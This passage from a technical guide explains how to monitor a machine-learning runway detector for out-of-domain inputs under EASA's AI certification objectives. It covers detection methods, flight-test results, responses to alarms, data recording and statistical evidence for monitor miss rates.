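For a small example, suppose the network has only two features. One is high when the image contains long straight edges, and the other is high when it contains painted markings. The engineers scale both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Images with clear edges usually have clear markings too, so the correlation is 0.8. For feature values a and b, the formula becomes

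d² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

A large, sharp runway might have a = 2 and b = 2, which gives a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. The ploughed road has strong edges but no markings, so a = 2 and b = −2, and the distance is 6.3. Separate checks on the two features would treat these images alike, because every value is two standard deviations from the average. A monitor that uses the Mahalanobis distance with a threshold of 3 would accept the runway image and reject the road image.

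If the features followed a normal distribution, about 1.1% of ordinary images would exceed this threshold. Real features seldom follow one, so it is safer to set the threshold from data, for example at the distance that 99% of a separate set of images stay below. Those images should show runways that are not in the original set, because a threshold based on familiar runways would probably cause many false alarms at new ones. Dario and colleagues split their data by runway because images of the same runway are too similar.

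The method is attractive for unfamiliar objects because it can react to things nobody listed. But training gives the network features for finding runways rather than for recognising strange images. If no feature responds to painted markings, the road and the runway produce nearly the same values and the distance stays small. Engineers cannot easily tell in advance which differences the features will preserve.

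Measuring the distance to a single average can also mislead. If half of the training runways are in green fields and half in deserts, the average may lie between the two groups, where there are no training images. An image that falls there would have a distance near zero. Measuring the distance to the nearest training images avoids this, but the aircraft then has to store many of them in compressed form.

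Dario and colleagues argue that engineers should not call feature-based methods OoD monitors. The features depend on both the image and the network, so engineers cannot tell from an alarm whether the image was unusual or the network processed an ordinary image badly. EXP-05 concerns the system's inputs, so an assessor could reasonably ask whether a feature-based monitor checks the input or the model.

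### Scores from the output

The check that needs the least computation uses the network's own score and rejects any output below a threshold such as 0.9. It catches many images on which the network is uncertain, but it accepts the ploughed road, which scored 0.99.

Engineers can calibrate the scores so that, of all the outputs with a score of 0.7, about 70% are correct. Cima and colleagues warn that large modern networks are often poorly calibrated, and describe a simple correction that rescales the scores using validation images. But this correction applies only to images like those in the validation set. They say the same limit applies to networks that learn to estimate their own uncertainty, as the landing network in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) does. Such an estimate presupposes that the input is in distribution,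 so it is weak evidence that it is.

Another score, called energy, uses information that softmax discards. Softmax depends only on the difference between the raw numbers for runway (r) and background (b), so r = 10 and b = 5 give the same score, 0.993, as r = 3 and b = −2. The energy score is based on ln(e^r + e^b), which is about 10 in the first case and about 3 in the second. If training images usually give values near 10, a value of 3 suggests an unfamiliar image. The method fails when an unfamiliar image produces large raw numbers, and ordinary training does not prevent this.

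The applicant can also compare outputs with one another. Separately trained networks may disagree about an unfamiliar image, but they may all make the same mistake if they learned from the same data. Checking for sudden jumps in the output between successive images catches isolated errors, but according to Cima and colleagues, errors caused by gaps in the training data are more likely to persist across images. The network would probably keep its corners on the road throughout the approach, so the guidance would look steady.

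Comparing the network's output with an outside source would work better on the snowy morning. If the road runs 60 metres to one side of the runway, then from half a mile away the network's corners are about 29 pixels from the runway's expected position, calculated from satellite position and a runway database. A one-degree error in the measured heading accounts for only about 8 pixels, so the mismatch is clear. At 3 miles the gap is only about 5 pixels, which the heading error could explain. This check detects a wrong answer whether or not the image is unusual.

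### DLR's flight test

In October 2022, Torens and colleagues tested a monitor made of several sub-monitors. It monitored a function that detects people on an air taxi's landing pad. They used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The detector was YOLOv7-tiny, a small neural network that draws boxes around objects.

Four sub-monitors checked height, speed, camera angle and position against the ODD. The team set the ODD's limits from the available training data and engineering judgement, and made them narrower than the OD's. The drone could fly at heights up to 100 metres and speeds up to 15 metres a second with the camera tilted up to 45 degrees, but the ODD allowed only heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and tilts up to 10 degrees. An OoD monitor checked the four image properties in the table above. Torens and colleagues also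 used the Mahalanobis distance to catch unusual combinations of those properties, but they computed it on the properties themselves rather than the network's features. The software treated the network's output as trustworthy only if every check passed.

The team made twelve flights, some deliberately outside the ODD, and recorded 6,993 images. They labelled a random sample of 587 images, which contained 684 mannequins. Across the whole sample, precision (the share of detections that were correct) was 0.74, and recall (the share of mannequins that the network found) was 0.51. For images inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

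This is good evidence that the declared limits mattered, but the flights outside them were mostly far outside. One was at 80 metres, and two had the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The result does not show that performance falls sharply just above 50 metres, so it does not confirm that 50 metres is the right limit. The network also missed about one mannequin in eight inside the ODD, where images are within the limits checked by the sub-monitors for measured parameters.

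For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres a second with the camera pointing straight down, so all the measured parameters were within the ODD, but the tape badly blurred the images. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those of the other flights, probably because blur mostly moves light between neighbouring pixels without much changing the overall mix of values. The edge property, however, never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated this flight from the others.

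Real faults will rarely be so easy to separate. The test covered one kind of blur at one airfield, and a sharp image of a smooth snowfield might also have few edges. Torens and colleagues treat OoD detection as part of ODD monitoring but evaluate the two separately, using network performance for the declared limits and image statistics for the blur. They do not report how often an alarm and an error by the network occurred on the same image.

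### Three kinds of monitor on the same runway images

Dario and colleagues measure this directly on a task similar to the runway finder's. They sort dangerous inputs into three groups: ODD violations, which are outside the declared conditions; OoD threats, which are inside those conditions but unlike the training data; and in-distribution errors, which are ordinary images that the network still gets wrong. A monitor for in-distribution errors looks for signs that an input is outside the "model scope", the set of inputs that the network handles correctly.

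In this scheme, the training distribution lies entirely inside the ODD, which Dario and colleagues acknowledge is a choice and need not be true. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the public data set they used met their ODD's geometric limits, and they removed the rest before training. If an applicant kept such images, the discriminator would accept them as familiar even though the ODD excludes them.

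Their ODD requires clear daylight, a single runway that is fully visible with distinct markings, and an aircraft inside a landing cone. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, with approach angles of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. The data contained no weather information, so the ODD monitor checked only the cone. The OoD monitor used DLR's four image properties. The model-scope monitor recorded features for correct detections, divided them into groups, put a box around each group and rejected features outside the boxes. It examines the features of each detected runway, so it has nothing to check when the network finds no runway.

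The network was YOLOv5-n, another small detector. It was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 new runways. Under the study's strict standard, a detection counted as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box covered at least 70% of their combined area. The following percentages come from the study's published rates.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Rejected images on which the network was wrong | Accepted images on which the network was wrong |
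|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD (landing cone) | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OoD (image properties) | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model scope (internal features) | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together rejected about half of the errors, as Dario and colleagues emphasise, but the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. On these images, the ODD and OoD monitors were hardly better than chance at finding wrong outputs. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better, and it caught just a fifth of the errors.

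The ODD monitor worked correctly. It had exact positions and rejected every image outside the cone, as EXP-05 would require. But the network worked almost as well outside the cone as inside, perhaps because many of the rejected images were only slightly outside. DLR's flights went much further beyond their limits, which probably explains why its filter improved the results so much. Dario and colleagues count every rejected image that the network handled correctly as a loss of availability. For an ODD monitor, this loss measures how cautious the declared limits are, not how often the monitor is wrong.

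In another experiment, they corrupted the test images in five ways at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the change. The results for medium severity were:

| Corruption | Network wrong without a monitor | Errors rejected by the OoD monitor | Correct outputs rejected by the OoD monitor | Errors rejected by the model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
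| Excess brightness | 45% | 99% | 98% | 28% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% |
| Frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Random noise | 60% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The OoD monitor was excellent at recognising most kinds of corruption. The exception was frosted blur, where it rejected only about as many images as it had without corruption, although the network's error rate nearly doubled. It also could not tell which corrupted images would cause errors, and rejected right and wrong outputs at almost the same rate. The model-scope monitor missed most of the errors under frosted blur. With random noise it did worse than chance, rejecting about 37% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues suggest that a disturbance which affects the network also affects a monitor that depends on it, so they recommend filtering out clearly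 abnormal images first.

Whether a monitor should reject foggy images depends on its purpose. An ODD monitor should reject them whether or not the network has found the runway, because the ODD excludes fog. The image check, which rejected most of the foggy images, was serving as the ODD monitor here because the landing-cone check could not detect fog. If its purpose had been only to catch the network's errors, those rejections would look wasteful, since the network was right on about three quarters of the foggy images.

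Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors they tested reject too many usable images for deployment in safety-critical systems. They chose simple methods to illustrate the categories, so more sophisticated detectors may well perform better. Their results still give an applicant good reason to test a monitor separately for ODD departures, unfamiliar images and network errors, since a high detection rate for one is little indication of the rate for the others.

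### Matching the method to the parameter

EASA's objectives are clearer about what the applicant should monitor than about how to do it. Under EXP-08, the applicant should also include the results of input, output and confidence monitoring in the list of recorded data, whichever methods it uses.

The applicant chooses the method, the image properties or network layer, the reference images, the threshold, and how to combine several checks. For the runway finder, a sensible start would be to check position and sun height directly, then check image properties to catch camera faults. Engineers can anticipate snow and photograph it, so a separate classifier trained on images of clear and snow-covered runways is likely to work better for snow than a general search for unfamiliar images. Feature distance could then catch some of the conditions the engineers did not anticipate, and a comparison with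 satellite position could catch a high-confidence error close to the runway.

| Kind of parameter or condition | Usable methods | Source of the threshold | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, height, approach angle | Range or joint check on sensor readings | Declared limit and measurement error | Accepts a wrong reading that falls within the limits |
| Height and direction of the sun | Calculation from time, position and heading | Declared limit | Rejects a usable image when cloud hides the sun |
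| Brightness, contrast, blur | Image properties, for the whole image or the area around the runway | Declared limit or training images | Misses a small affected area, or a fault that leaves the chosen properties unchanged |
| Fog or rain | Weather report, image properties | Declared limit or labelled images | Relies on an old report, or misses thin fog |
| Snow on the runway, visible markings | Classifier trained for the condition | Labelled images from both sides of the limit | Misses a form of the condition that the labelled images lack |
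| Unusual combinations of measured values or image properties | Mahalanobis distance on those values | Recorded or training data | Rejects combinations that are permitted but rare |
| Unfamiliar objects | Autoencoder, feature distance | Separate images of ordinary conditions | Accepts an object that resembles a runway in the features, or rejects a harmless one |
| Wrong output, whatever the input | Output scores, comparison between images, comparison with satellite position | Measured errors and position accuracy | Accepts a confident, steady error, or one too small for the position data to reveal |

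## What the system does after a detection

Under EASA's MOC-SA-01-3, the right response to a flagged input depends on which boundary the input has crossed. Outside the ODD, the AI/ML constituent should have functions that let it "continue to deliver the intended behaviour". Outside the OD, the system cannot fulfil its intended function, so EASA expects monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

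### Outside the ODD but inside the OD

The applicant decides which case applies to snow. If the runway finder's OD includes snow-covered runways but the ODD excludes them, the system has to work in snow without the network. The constituent then needs a second way to calculate the deviation from the approach path, perhaps from satellite position and a runway database. When the monitor detects snow, ordinary software discards the network's runway corners and uses the second calculation.

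Switching to satellite guidance can itself cause problems. On the snowy morning, an aeroplane that has followed the network's guidance is lined up with a road 60 metres to one side of the runway. From half a mile away, that is an error of 3.7 degrees. If the needle on the display reaches full deflection at 2.5 degrees, it will jump from the centre to the edge when the system switches. Without an explanation, the pilot might distrust the satellite guidance, even though it is correct.

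The response is simpler in EASA's own landing use case, where the system disables its outputs when it detects an OoD input or estimates high uncertainty, and the pilot can no longer use it. This is hard to reconcile with continuing to deliver the intended behaviour. An applicant could resolve this by defining the intended behaviour as "guidance of a stated accuracy, or none". But a system that never gave guidance would meet that definition, so the applicant would also need an availability requirement, such as guidance on at least 95% of approaches inside the OD.

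The applicant can also avoid the first case by narrowing the OD until it excludes everything the ODD excludes. The aircraft then needs no second source of guidance. This approach is cheaper, and MOC-SA-01-3 does not rule it out, but the pilot has to manage without guidance more often.

The new greenhouses fit neither case, because they break no declared limit. If an OoD detector flags them, the applicant still has to choose a response. The cautious one is to disable the output, as in the landing use case.

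### Outside the OD

If the OD excludes snow, the system should withdraw the guidance and alert the pilot, who then follows a set procedure. The procedure might be to continue by eye if the runway is clearly visible and to go around otherwise. Just blanking the display would probably not be enough, since a busy pilot could take several seconds to notice or mistake the blank display for a brief dropout.

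The landing use case also includes a function that signals when the pilot should abort the landing. This signal looks very much like a suggestion for action, but EASA justifies the system's Level 1A rating on the grounds that the system makes no such suggestions. An applicant who copies this design may have to accept Level 1B.

### What the pilot learns, and when

Two EASA objectives cover the pilot's response. Under EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for handling the possible outputs of the ODD monitor and the confidence monitor. Under EXP-19, the end user should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. EASA gives no anticipated means of compliance for either objective.

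Because EXP-18 covers two monitors, the procedures must cover disagreement between them. On the snowy morning, the ODD monitor may raise an alarm while the network's score is 0.99. An untrained pilot who sees both could reasonably trust the score. The procedure should give the ODD alarm precedence, because the score means little outside the ODD. Low confidence inside the ODD might need only a check against the view from the window. A procedure for a monitor that has stopped working would also be sensible.

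The applicant has to define "timely" in EXP-19 as a number of seconds. Suppose the monitor takes 2 seconds to react, the pilot takes 4, and the aeroplane needs another 3 to stop descending. On a three-degree approach at 70 knots, the aeroplane loses about 45 feet during those 9 seconds. An alert at 300 feet leaves plenty of height to recover, but one at 50 feet is nearly useless. EASA notes in its guidance on the timing of explanations that an end user in a time-critical situation gains nothing from a real-time explanation. Close to the ground, a short warning is therefore better than a diagnosis, which the pilot can read later.

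These objectives may not apply to a Level 1A display. EASA places both under operational explainability, where it considers the existing human-factors rules sufficient for Level 1A. However, its landing use case, which is rated 1A, addresses EXP-19 but not EXP-18. Whether the objectives apply may make little practical difference, because the safety assessment applies to every AI-based system and MOC-SA-01-3 already calls for alerts and procedures.

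The prototype display in the use case offers some protection if every monitor fails. It shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked, so a pilot who looked at it on the snowy morning could see that the corners were on a road. But the pilot would have to study a small picture during the final approach.

### How long an exceedance must last

None of these provisions specifies how long an input must stay outside a boundary before the system reacts. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, and the monitor flags 1% of ordinary images and 90% of images with snow. The applicant could require several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm. If errors on successive images were independent, the results for a two-minute approach would be:

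| Flagged images required in a row | False alarms | Average time to detect snow | Height lost in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 12 per approach | 0.1 seconds | Less than 1 foot |
| 3 | About 1 in 840 approaches | 0.4 seconds | 2 feet |
| 20 | Practically none | 7.2 seconds | 45 feet |

Requiring three flagged images in a row before the system responds looks like a good compromise, but successive images are not independent. The rule mainly filters out brief, isolated flags. If the monitor reacts to a harmless new hangar, it may flag every image for half a minute, and the rule will not help.

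The best delay also depends on the parameter. Half a second of blur may be caused by turbulence, so it makes sense to wait, but waiting doesn't help if the airport is missing from the list in the OD.

### Whether to alert or disengage

A system that shows a warning but keeps the guidance on the display leaves the pilot with more information, some of which may be wrong. Removing the guidance protects the pilot from errors the system makes with high confidence, such as mistaking a road for a runway. If the display is used in clear weather, the pilot loses little when the guidance is removed, because they can land by eye.

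The decision is harder if the guidance controls an autopilot. A sudden disengagement close to the ground leaves the pilot flying an aeroplane that may already be off course. EASA says linking its landing system to an autopilot would require the applicant to consider more severe failure conditions. In that design, the autopilot might have to start a climb automatically when it loses the guidance.

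EASA's other relevant use case is an experimental Boeing system that taxis an airliner. When the system detects an obstacle, it stops, follows the obstacle or goes around it. One crew member monitors the system, and the crew can override or disconnect it at any time. The pilots decide beforehand whether the expected environmental conditions suit the system, so they effectively act as the OD monitor. The use case includes no response to conditions that change during the taxi, such as a sudden snow shower. Stopping would often be safe on a taxiway, but an aeroplane on approach cannot stop.

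### When to restore the guidance

If the system withdraws guidance at an approach angle of 4 degrees and restores it just below 4, the display may switch on and off repeatedly. The applicant could design the system to restore guidance only after the angle has stayed below 3.7 degrees for five seconds. But near the runway, height errors can change the calculated angle by more than this 0.3-degree difference. A simpler rule would be to keep guidance off for the rest of the approach once the system has withdrawn it below 500 feet.

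EASA's closest guidance on this subject is HF-32, a human-factors objective under which the system should propose a solution to a failure. According to its anticipated MOC, end users need to know how long restoring normal operation will take. The pilot needs the same information when the system leaves the ODD, although this is not strictly a failure, since nothing has broken.

### Nuisance alerts and missed ones

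A more sensitive monitor can make the system less safe if it raises so many false alarms that pilots stop trusting it. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 approaches, 100 are outside the domain. Monitor A detects 99 of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other approaches, or 198 times, so two thirds of its alarms are false. Monitor B detects 95 but raises only 20 false alarms.

If pilots ignore one in ten of A's alarms and one in a hundred of B's, about 11 departures from the domain get no response with A and 6 with B. An assessor who looked only at detection rates would choose A, the worse monitor in this example. These rates of ignoring alarms are invented, and the applicant would need trials with pilots to find realistic ones.

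In its discussion of trust, EASA notes that poor reliability and bad experiences can lead an end user to turn a system off. A pilot who does this stops the false alarms but also loses the good guidance.

### Backup, shutdown and independence

Even with a monitor and a response to its alarms, the applicant may be unable to meet every objective on learning assurance and explainability. Under SRM-01, the applicant should decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection, which EASA calls safety risk mitigation. The system is more likely to need one as its AI level and criticality increase. Relevant service experience also counts in the decision.

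Objective SRM-02 concerns providing that layer. In its anticipated MOC, EASA suggests monitoring the constituent's output and making the system harmless ("passivation"), with recovery through a traditional backup. For the runway finder, a monitor could compare the network's corners with the runway's expected position and switch to satellite guidance if they disagree. EASA also suggests letting the end user switch the function off to avoid distraction from wrong outputs, though this helps only if the pilot has noticed that the outputs are wrong.

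This layer can compensate only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability. An applicant cannot offer an off switch in place of the safety assessment's measures for data outside the ODD.

The safety assessment may also require the backup to be independent of the constituent. EASA wants applicants to check that items that should be independent have uncorrelated errors. If the network and the backup are each wrong on 1% of approaches and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1 approach in 10,000. If half of the backup's errors coincide with the network's, both are wrong on 1 approach in 200. A second network that used the same camera could easily have correlated errors.

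The landing use case is a poor model for responding to a detection because one processing unit prepares the images, calculates the guidance and determines whether to enable the output. A fault in that unit could corrupt the guidance and also prevent the system from withdrawing it. According to the use case, the applicant can fully meet the learning assurance and explainability objectives and needs no further mitigation. EASA does not intend its use cases to be complete, so an applicant should not expect to rely on this conclusion.

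### What the aircraft records

Some problems become visible only after the flight. Under SA-02, the applicant should identify the data needed for a continuous safety assessment while the system is in service. The data should reveal safety events and worsening trends, and show whether the assumptions about the ODD still hold. Under EXP-08, the recorded data should include the monitoring results. EXP-09 covers the means to record and retrieve the data. The anticipated MOC for SA-02 refers to a recording list in "MOC EXP-04-2", which does not exist. EASA presumably means EXP-09-2, which EXP-08 cites.

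EASA distinguishes three uses of the data:

| User | Purpose | Crash-protected recorder |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Check that crews use the system safely, as part of safety management | Not required |
| The applicant | Check performance and design assumptions in service | Not required |
| Accident investigators | Reconstruct what the system and the crew did | Required on an aircraft |

Recording should start automatically by the time the system begins operating and continue until it stops. The record should show the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour. It should also contain the sequence of inputs and outputs during the event and, where possible, before it. The recorder therefore needs a buffer that always holds the most recent data, for example the last 30 seconds.

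Storage can be a problem, because ten uncompressed images a second for two minutes take up 944 megabytes. Twenty numbers per image, such as the ODD parameters, the corners and the monitor's results, would take up only about 0.1 megabytes.

When storage is limited, EASA's landing use case allows the system to record only its outputs, or only situations with high uncertainty or a disagreement with other sensors. This would help engineers investigate individual events but not calculate how often a condition occurs. If the recorder has kept 12 difficult approaches to narrow runways, they cannot tell whether the aeroplane made 20 approaches to such runways or 600. Recording only when the domain monitor raises an alarm would be worse, because the record would omit everything the monitor missed. Recording a short summary of every approach avoids both problems.

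### Finding a shift over many flights

An in-flight monitor that checks one input at a time cannot detect a distribution shift, such as the Finnish operator's many approaches with a low sun.

The mix of runway widths could shift in the same way. Suppose the applicant assumed that 20% of approaches would be to runways narrower than 23 metres, but a flying school makes 60% of its approaches to a 20-metre runway, which the ODD allows. The in-flight monitor correctly raises no alarm, but if the network performs worse on narrow runways, its average failure rate might rise from 1.2% to 2.6%.

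Under SA-03, the applicant should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking its assumptions. Here the metric could be the share of approaches to narrow runways, with a target of 20%. With an evaluation period of 100 approaches and a threshold of 30 narrow-runway approaches, the check would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. It would almost certainly detect the flying school's 60%, and it would detect a rise to 35% about 88% of the time, but a rise to 25% only about 15%.

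With 400 approaches and a threshold of 100, the false-alarm rate is similar and the check detects a rise to 25% about half the time. But an aeroplane that makes ten approaches a week needs 40 weeks to collect the data. Pooling data from several aeroplanes is faster but can hide one that flies a different mix. If nine aeroplanes fly the expected mix and the tenth belongs to the school, the fleet's share is only 24%.

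Checking each parameter separately can also miss a shift. If a low sun and a wet runway each occur independently on 20% of approaches, they coincide on 4%. That figure could rise to 20% without any change in how often each condition occurs.

For aircraft, EASA suggests implementing SA-03 through a "CCMR approach". A candidate certification maintenance requirement (CCMR) is a periodic check that the applicant proposes because the safety assessment relies on it. The check for shift could then become a task scheduled at a fixed interval, like an inspection of a mechanical part.

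Under ORG-03, the organisation should have a process for analysing the data and resolving any problems it finds. One approach EASA suggests is to repeat the original safety assessment with data from service. If a failure rate of 2.6% still meets the safety objectives, the applicant may only need to correct its assumptions. If not, the applicant could prohibit approaches to narrow runways, or train a new model and seek approval for the change.

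This stage has firmer legal backing than the monitor itself. Part 21, the EU's existing rules on aircraft certification, already requires collecting and analyzing service data and reporting potentially unsafe conditions. If EASA finds a condition unsafe, it can order corrective action through an airworthiness directive. It is less clear how the applicant gets the data from the flying school. Under the anticipated MOC for EXP-09, "those entitled" should have timely and complete access, but EASA does not define who they are.

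### When nobody on board can respond

EXP-18 and EXP-19 both rely on an end user who can act. At Level 3A, the user acts only after an alert. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and terminates one flight. At Level 3B, nobody can receive the alert or follow the procedure.

Even at Level 3A, an alert may not be enough. One person might be supervising ten aircraft, all on approach to the same city, when it starts to snow. All ten monitors would raise an alarm at about the same time. If the supervisor needs 20 seconds for each aircraft, the last one waits three minutes for attention, and by then it has probably landed or crashed. Each aircraft therefore needs a safe response, such as a go-around, that it can start without the supervisor.

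*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of supervision in EASA's draft Proposed Issue 03. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. Both should satisfy Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires effective human oversight.

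For a runway finder on an aircraft without a pilot, the oversight system would receive the monitor's alarm and order the go-around. To catch anything the monitor missed, it would also need its own information, perhaps from satellite position or another sensor. The same snow may cover every runway nearby, so the oversight system has to find an airport inside the OD that the aircraft has enough fuel to reach.

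Torens and colleagues report a demonstration in which an aircraft aborted its landing because there were mannequins on the landing pad. The manoeuvre is therefore feasible, but in this case it was triggered by an obstacle, not a departure from the ODD.

NPA 2025-07 may not cover this situation. According to Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety*, the draft anticipates uses from basic assistance to human–AI teaming, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. Specific rules for Level 3 may therefore have to wait for later proposals.

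The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. That would rule out a Level 3B runway finder, however well its monitor worked. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific conference leaves more room for automation. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations, and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

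## Showing that the monitor works

The response to an alarm, whether by a pilot or an automatic function, depends on the monitor raising it at the right time. Issue 02 has detailed provisions on how to show that a network such as the runway finder's works inside its ODD, but very little on how to show that the monitor detects inputs from outside it.

### What the safety assessment covers

In the safety assessment under SA-01, EASA keeps the usual sequence of aviation safety work. Engineers identify the hazards, set safety objectives, choose an architecture and derive requirements, and at the end they verify that the product meets them. The result should be at least as safe as an equivalent system without machine learning. Several anticipated means of compliance concern the learned part:

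| Provision | What the applicant does | For the runway finder |
|---|---|---|
| MOC-SA-01-2 | Defines performance metrics that also indicate how reliable the constituent is | Share of approaches with a corner more than 5 pixels from its true position |
| MOC-SA-01-6 | Lists the ways the constituent can fail and the means of detecting each | No runway found; runway reported in the wrong place |
| MOC-SA-01-7 | Uses the metrics to estimate conservatively how probable each failure is | Wrong place on at most 1 approach in 1,000 |
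| MOC-SA-01-8 | Adds a margin for performance on new data | 1 in 1,000 becomes 1.5 in 1,000 |
| MOC-SA-01-9 | Verifies that the implementation meets the safety requirements, including those on independence | Tests of the installed system against each requirement |

The metric values come from tests under two learning assurance objectives, LM-09 for the trained model and IMP-06 for the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware.

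EASA also outlines a nine-step procedure that connects these provisions, and parts of it could help with the monitor. Engineers analyse how post-processing changes the failure probabilities. A monitor that blocks the network's output works like post-processing, so the applicant could claim credit for the failures it blocks. Engineers also look for regions of the ODD where the network makes unusually large errors. If these errors concentrate in approaches with the sun below 8 degrees, the applicant might raise the ODD's lower limit from 5 degrees to 8 and have the monitor check the new limit.

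But the metrics describe performance inside the ODD. EASA calls for detection of inputs outside the ODD in MOC-SA-01-3 but doesn't explain how to measure it. The margin in MOC-SA-01-8 doesn't cover snow either, because it allows only for new images of the kind the engineers planned for, such as a dry runway at an unfamiliar airport.

EASA's treatment of uncertainty has the same limit. The applicant classifies each source of uncertainty as aleatory (randomness, such as sensor noise) or epistemic (a lack of knowledge). An ODD definition that omits snow is an epistemic problem. EASA leaves such problems to learning assurance, where the applicant can fix them with better data or a better ODD, but only if someone notices the omission.

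Like the monitoring objectives, these provisions specify no detection rate, false-alarm limit or reference set of out-of-domain inputs for testing a monitor. Neither EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 nor its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 provides any of these. The closest thing to a criterion is in EASA's 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, where the agency suggests asking applicants whether their validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

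An assessor can still ask for evidence, because under MOC-SA-01-9 the applicant has to verify every safety requirement. If the safety assessment leads to a requirement that the monitor miss no more than one false runway in 100, the applicant has to show that the monitor meets it.

### Deriving the miss rate

For the runway finder, the probability that a false runway reaches the pilot on a given approach is

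P = (p_in × f_in × u_in) + (p_out × f_out × m)

Here p_in and p_out are the shares of approaches inside and outside the ODD, and f_in and f_out are the corresponding probabilities that the network reports a false runway. The term u_in is the share of false runways inside the ODD that no check catches, and m is the share of those outside it that the monitor misses.

Suppose, as before, that the limit for P is 1 in 100,000, p_out is 1 in 100 and f_out is 1 in 10. A miss rate m of 1 in 100 would use up the whole limit and leave nothing for errors inside the ODD. If the applicant reserves half of the limit for those errors, m must be no higher than 1 in 200.

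The metrics in Issue 02 provide f_in. The applicant can estimate p_out from weather records and flight data, but has to run the network on images from outside the ODD to get f_out.

An applicant can easily underestimate m by measuring the monitor's miss rate over all out-of-domain inputs instead of only those that mislead the network. For example, if the applicant tests 10,000 out-of-domain approaches, the network might report a false runway on 1,000 of them and the monitor might miss 100 of the 10,000, or 1%. An image that resembles a runway may both mislead the network and pass the monitor's checks. If 80 of the 100 misses are among the false runways, m is 8%, and false runways from outside the ODD reach the pilot eight times as often as the applicant calculated. Checking independent items for correlated errors, as EASA advises in MOC-SA-01-9, would reveal this, because the applicant would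 expect only about 10 joint errors in this test if the errors were unrelated.

### Which checks need statistics

To show that a monitor correctly checks a limit on position or sun height, engineers can review its code, test it at and around the limit, and analyse the sensor errors. EASA wants traditional safety methods for items without machine learning. These methods rely on development assurance to make software errors sufficiently unlikely, and do not assign software a failure probability. This works for a range check because the requirement describes exactly what the check detects, which is crossing the limit.

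A check on image properties may use equally ordinary code, but it can fail even when that code is correct. The software might correctly compare the share of edge pixels with a threshold and still miss a snow-covered runway, because that share is a poor sign of snow. The applicant has to test the check on images to find out how often this happens.

Like the network, a learned detector may respond unpredictably to images unlike those it was trained on, so the applicant would need learning assurance for the monitor as well.

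### What a test without misses can support

Suppose the applicant tests the monitor on n independent out-of-domain approaches, and it detects all of them. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials and no misses, the applicant can claim a miss rate of at most 1%, and with 3,000 a rate of at most 0.1%. With one miss, the 1% claim requires about 475 trials, and with two misses about 630. The applicant should fix the number of trials in advance, because the bound no longer holds if engineers keep adding trials until the result looks good.

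Claiming only 1% after a perfect result is conservative, as EASA wants. Under its existing guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, engineers should account for imprecise failure data in a way that does not compromise safety.

A target of 1 in 200 requires 600 trials. In the example, each trial must be an approach on which the network reports a false runway, because m counts only those. The network does this on one in ten approaches outside the ODD, so the applicant needs about 6,000 out-of-domain approaches. If only one approach in 100 is outside the ODD, the applicant would have to record 600,000 ordinary approaches to get that many. In practice, the applicant will have to seek out bad conditions or create them.

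False alarms are much easier to test, because ordinary flights supply the data. If the monitor raises no alarm on 1,500 independent approaches inside the ODD, the applicant can claim a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 500 approaches.

### The kinds of input in the test

The bound holds only for the mixture of inputs in the test. Suppose 270 of the 300 trials show a runway under fresh snow and 30 show patches of half-melted snow. For the half-melted snow alone, the bound is about 10%. A monitor that misses 8% of such cases has an 8% chance of detecting all 30. If half of the snowy runways in a mild winter have half-melted snow, this monitor's overall miss rate would be at least 4%, although the test appeared to support a bound of 1%.

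The applicant could test each kind of input separately. Ten kinds at 300 trials each would take 3,000 trials, but 95% confidence in each claim gives less than 95% confidence that all ten are true. To be 95% confident in all ten, the applicant could use 99.5% for each, which takes about 530 trials per kind.

Testing the monitor on snow images, however many, doesn't show that it will detect greenhouses. To estimate how well it detects kinds of input that nobody listed, the applicant can only test it on kinds that played no part in its design. Engineers might hold back 20 kinds, such as construction vehicles and flooded fields, until the detector and its threshold are final. If the monitor detected all 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of kinds it misses would be about 14%. This bound assumes that the 20 kinds are a random sample of the unlisted kinds the aircraft will meet, and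 nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

### Successive images are not separate trials

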